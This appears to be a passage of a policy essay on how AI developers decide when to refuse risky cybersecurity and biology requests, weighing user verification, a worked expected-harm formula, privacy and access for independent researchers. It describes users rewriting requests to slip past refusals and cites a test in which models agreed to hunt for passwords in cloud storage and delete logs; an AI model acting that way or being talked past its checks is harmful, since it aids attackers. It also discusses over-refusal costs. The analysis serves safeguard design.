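A risk budget like the military's would need to deduct an amount of risk for each request. No fixed amount works, because rephrasing a question adds little risk, while the next step of an attack may add a lot.

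Wybitul would avoid the problem by refusing the doubtful pieces by default, so that an attacker would need real credentials to collect any of them. Wybitul estimates that this would affect at most 0.85% of queries, the share affected if every question about pathogens required verification. By comparison, one set of classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5%. The 0.85% would include most of what some biologists ask, but they would have to verify themselves only once.

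Counting requests also requires records of them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company may limit access to its more permissive models where it stores no data, or where customers reach the models through another company's platform. The restriction is reasonable because a developer can't add up requests it doesn't see.

### Checks before refusals

A login check works because it establishes whether the person owns the account, which the risk score left uncertain. An AI developer wants to know what a person will do with an answer, and no login code or hardware key can show that. A certificate or an employer's confirmation is better evidence, but it still describes the person's past.

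Wybitul has a good argument for offering checks anyway. If a developer asks for proof only where it would otherwise refuse, users who provide it get an answer and those who decline are no worse off. The developer must still keep out almost all dangerous users, and a check that is excellent for a bank may not be strict enough.

Wybitul also suggests matching the response to the classifier's confidence. If confidence is high that a topic is restricted, the system refuses and tells the user which proof would unlock it. If confidence is low, the system can write an answer and review it before showing it to the user. For dangerous information, this early review is much better than the hospitals' method of opening the record and reviewing later, because it can still prevent harm.

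### Errors in each context

A safeguard can fail for one group even when its average error rate is low, so a developer should measure errors separately for anonymous users, verified users and each profession it serves. It should also count mistakes in verification. In an earlier version of its rules for security professionals, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still be blocked from legitimate work. That version included no rates for either problem.

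An AI developer has no equivalent of the disputed charges that a bank can count, so it has to plant harmful requests and see how many its safeguards catch in each context. This tests only the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of, so it is less reliable for verified users, whose misuse might look like their ordinary work.

### A worked refusal policy

The cost formula for payments can be turned into a policy for refusals. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *B* the benefit of helping an honest user and *H* the harm from helping a dangerous one. The model should answer when

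(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 5,000, the break-even probability is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which applies the rule to four cases.

| User | *p* | *H* | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.999 | 5 | Refuse |
| Vetted | 0.00001 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.05 | Allow |
| Vetted, but one request in 1,000 comes from a stolen account used for harm | 0.00101 | 5,000 | 0.999 | 5.05 | Refuse |
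| Vetted, with greater possible harm | 0.00001 | 5,000,000 | 1.0 | 50 | Refuse |

Vetting makes a request 100 times less likely to be harmful, but a small amount of account theft cancels that improvement. The policy returns to refusing once thieves send more than about one in 5,300 requests from vetted accounts. A stricter background check wouldn't help, because even if every vetted person were honest, the thieves' requests alone would have an expected harm of 5. Hardware keys and short sessions are therefore as important to this policy as the vetting.

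Other changes to the numbers would also change the result. If only one anonymous request in 10,000 were harmful, the expected harm would fall to 0.5 and the model should answer everyone. If *H* were 100,000 instead of 5,000, it should refuse even the vetted user. With the original probabilities, vetting changes the decision only when *H* is between about 1,000 and 100,000. Nobody can estimate the harm from a hacking request precisely enough to be confident whether it falls below, within or above that range.

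In the last row, the vetted user would qualify only if fewer than one request in five million were harmful. By the rule for clean trials, a developer would need about 15 million requests from vetted users, all known to be harmless, to show this with 95% confidence. No developer has that evidence, and even with that many requests, a developer wouldn't know which ones were harmless.

The formula is also vulnerable to persuasion. A user who convinced the system that her work was worth 51 instead of 1 would get the answer even at the higher level of harm. McGraw's plan had the same weakness when it let need outweigh any risk. A hard limit prevents this by ignoring the claimed benefit. It will sometimes refuse a scientist whose work is that valuable, for example during an epidemic, and she would have to get help from people who can examine her case.

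Below the hard limit, a weaker answer from a less capable model may be better than a refusal. If that answer gave honest users 60% of the benefit but let attackers do only 1% of the harm, the anonymous user's request would have an expected benefit of about 0.6 and an expected harm of 0.05. The weaker answer would then be worth offering to everyone.

### Where the comparison fails

An AI developer can't take back an answer the way a bank can sometimes reverse a transfer. The developer can suspend the user's account, but she keeps whatever she has already learned, so the decision whether to answer matters much more than the decision whether to approve a payment.

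The developer also can't copy Stripe's method of approving a random sample of suspicious requests to see how they turn out. It would help some dangerous users and usually wouldn't learn what happened afterward.

A customer can't get a payment past a fraud model by arguing for it. A user can try this with an AI, because her request both states the task and serves as evidence about her, and she can keep rewriting it until that evidence looks better. When Linder and colleagues tested three leading models, all three refused to help extract data from a website that tried to block automated collection, but agreed to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords and then delete the logs, which seems considerably worse. A safer design would separate the task from the story around it and give a user more help only on the basis of independently checked facts.

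The possible loss also has no obvious limit, unlike the loss on a payment. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests do one unit of harm each and the other does a million. The average is about 1,001, but a developer that had seen only the ordinary cases would estimate it at one. For categories like this, past incidents are a poor basis for estimating *H*, and the developer has to consider the worst plausible case.

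Refusing a payment stops it, but a user refused by one AI model can try another. In February 2026, OpenAI predicted that many providers would soon offer models capable of hacking, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an Amazon analysis of research on the model. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

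Security researcher Katie Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Other researchers feared that defenders would lose tools that their adversaries kept. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning. Its draft scale for grading ways around its safeguards gives the lowest rating to any method that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools.

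In the worked policy, if attackers could get equally good help elsewhere 90% of the time, *H* would fall from 5,000 to 500 and the anonymous user would get an answer. But if honest users could go elsewhere just as easily, *B* would fall to 0.1 and the model would refuse again. So the existence of other models justifies helping only when attackers can switch more easily than honest users. That may well be true when the honest user is a bank whose rules forbid foreign models, but it is less true of a freelancer. The argument is also weakest for the most capable model on the market, because no other model offers equally good help.

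Finally, AI agents affect people outside the conversation. Verifying a tester's identity doesn't establish that a website's owner has agreed to the test. An agent can also work for hours with no user available to pass a step-up check. OpenAI advises developers to block an agent's action if no review is possible. Linder and colleagues suggest separate permissions for advice and action, so that a model might be allowed to explain an attack but not carry it out.

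### Who is asking, or what they ask for

Developers disagree about whether a refusal should depend mainly on the user or on the request. OpenAI argued for basing it mainly on the user in April 2026, when it expanded trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who can use them.

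OpenAI argues that defenders and attackers need the same help, so the risk depends on the user and how much the company knows about her, as well as on the model. OpenAI also thinks it is neither practical nor appropriate for a company to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It prefers objective tests, such as an identity check, that software can increasingly carry out. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. At the time, Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations.

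OpenAI's own rules don't fully live up to this. OpenAI also considers Daybreak applicants' ability to strengthen the wider security community. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about that, and the criterion favors applicants who are already well known.

Linder and colleagues argue for judging the request, because a user who lies about her purpose must still ask in some way for help with an attack to get it. One of their examples is an instruction to reconfigure a hospital's backup power system. Most of it is routine, but one line would delay the switch to emergency power unless the requester's own staff account was still active. An identity check would make the request look safer by confirming that she works at the hospital, but a careful reader would see that it could kill patients if she lost her job.

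Judging the request works badly when honest and dishonest people make identical requests, as they often do in penetration testing. It also depends on ratings that may be unreliable. Linder and colleagues call their experts' estimates of how often honest people make a request "highly subjective", because each expert relied on experience at particular companies.

In practice, both sides use more than one kind of evidence. Linder and colleagues suggest more permissive policies for verified users, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for its most trusted customers. The worked policy is one way to combine evidence about the request with evidence about the user. The request largely determines *H*, and the user's identity mainly affects *p*. When the possible harm is below about 1,000 or above about 100,000, the decision is the same for anonymous and vetted users. Between those values,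 it depends on who the user is. A developer should therefore classify the request first and ask for identification only if the answer could change the decision.

That order would also protect privacy, since most people would never need to identify themselves. It wouldn't satisfy a penetration tester, though, because much of her work falls in the middle range.

### The objection from privacy

Verified access creates a record of who asked which dangerous question. Besides checking identities, Anthropic requires members of its security programme to let it keep their data, unless they belong to an exempt organization. A thief or a hostile government could learn a lot from such records. A researcher who investigates spyware used by her own government might reasonably refuse to join.

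Supporters of verification often point to banks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that governments require banks to check customers' identities to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, and that banks may also review a customer's past transactions. It suggests that AI developers could do similar checks before giving access to dual-use abilities. But for an AI developer, a similar review would mean reading past conversations, which can reveal a user's unpublished research, health and politics.

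Wybitul acknowledges the risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, Anthropic's system for monitoring how people use its models while protecting their privacy. These measures would reduce how much of users' conversations staff read, but the developer would still know who each verified user was.

A stronger reply would be to keep a researcher's identity separate from her requests. An outside body could check her documents and tell the developer only that she qualifies, so the developer would see her requests without learning her name. The outside body would not see her requests. Investigators with a court order could combine the two sets of records. This would protect her from a leak at either organization, though not from a government that could compel both to hand over their records.

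### Researchers without an institution

Many people who find software flaws work alone. OpenAI and Anthropic let individuals apply only for their lowest level of trusted access, which on the newest models excludes help with writing exploits. OpenAI says some individuals have higher access as an exception, but others can't apply for it.

The evidence that Anthropic accepts shows how much an institution matters. A testing firm can support its application for the middle tier with one recent public credit, in its own name, for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least two certified testers. A freelancer with ten credits of her own can't apply at all, although she has stronger evidence of skill than the firm with one. She might qualify if she registered a company and had her next discovery credited to it, but that would add little evidence of her honesty.

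Large companies have found it easier to get started. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that have signed up, including Bank of America, BlackRock and NVIDIA. Eight of the 17 are banks or investment firms. Aspen Digital warns that when companies choose early users privately, parts of critical infrastructure may go unprotected. Those left out also have to guess whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships".

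Individuals have little recourse when verification fails. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing access through a technical fault and reapplying on the advice of support staff. The user was then told that their identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible, and support said it couldn't restore the earlier approval. Another user was told neither their status nor the reason for the change. A few posts can't show how common this was, but they show that an automated check can be objective and still leave people with no useful way to appeal.

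Developers have some good replies. An institution can supervise its staff, manage their devices and answer for misuse, which is protection a person working alone can't match. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to expand the company's verification programme. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to security work, with Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients.

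The money should make some software safer, but all four of those recipients are organizations, and credits don't give a freelancer permission to use a restricted feature. Wybitul's proposal is closer to what she needs. If a researcher can't get the usual certificate, for instance because her country doesn't issue one, the developer would review her case by hand. This is slow and expensive, but it could start with people who have a public record of reporting flaws responsibly. Their permission could cover only one piece of software whose owner has invited testing, which would limit the damage if the reviewer made a mistake.

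Excluding these researchers harms safety as well as being unfair. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers have left restricted American models for open ones, including Chinese models, partly because they can run them on their own computers. A developer that turns such a researcher away loses the chance to learn from her work, and if she is one of the few who mean harm, it can no longer detect what she is doing.
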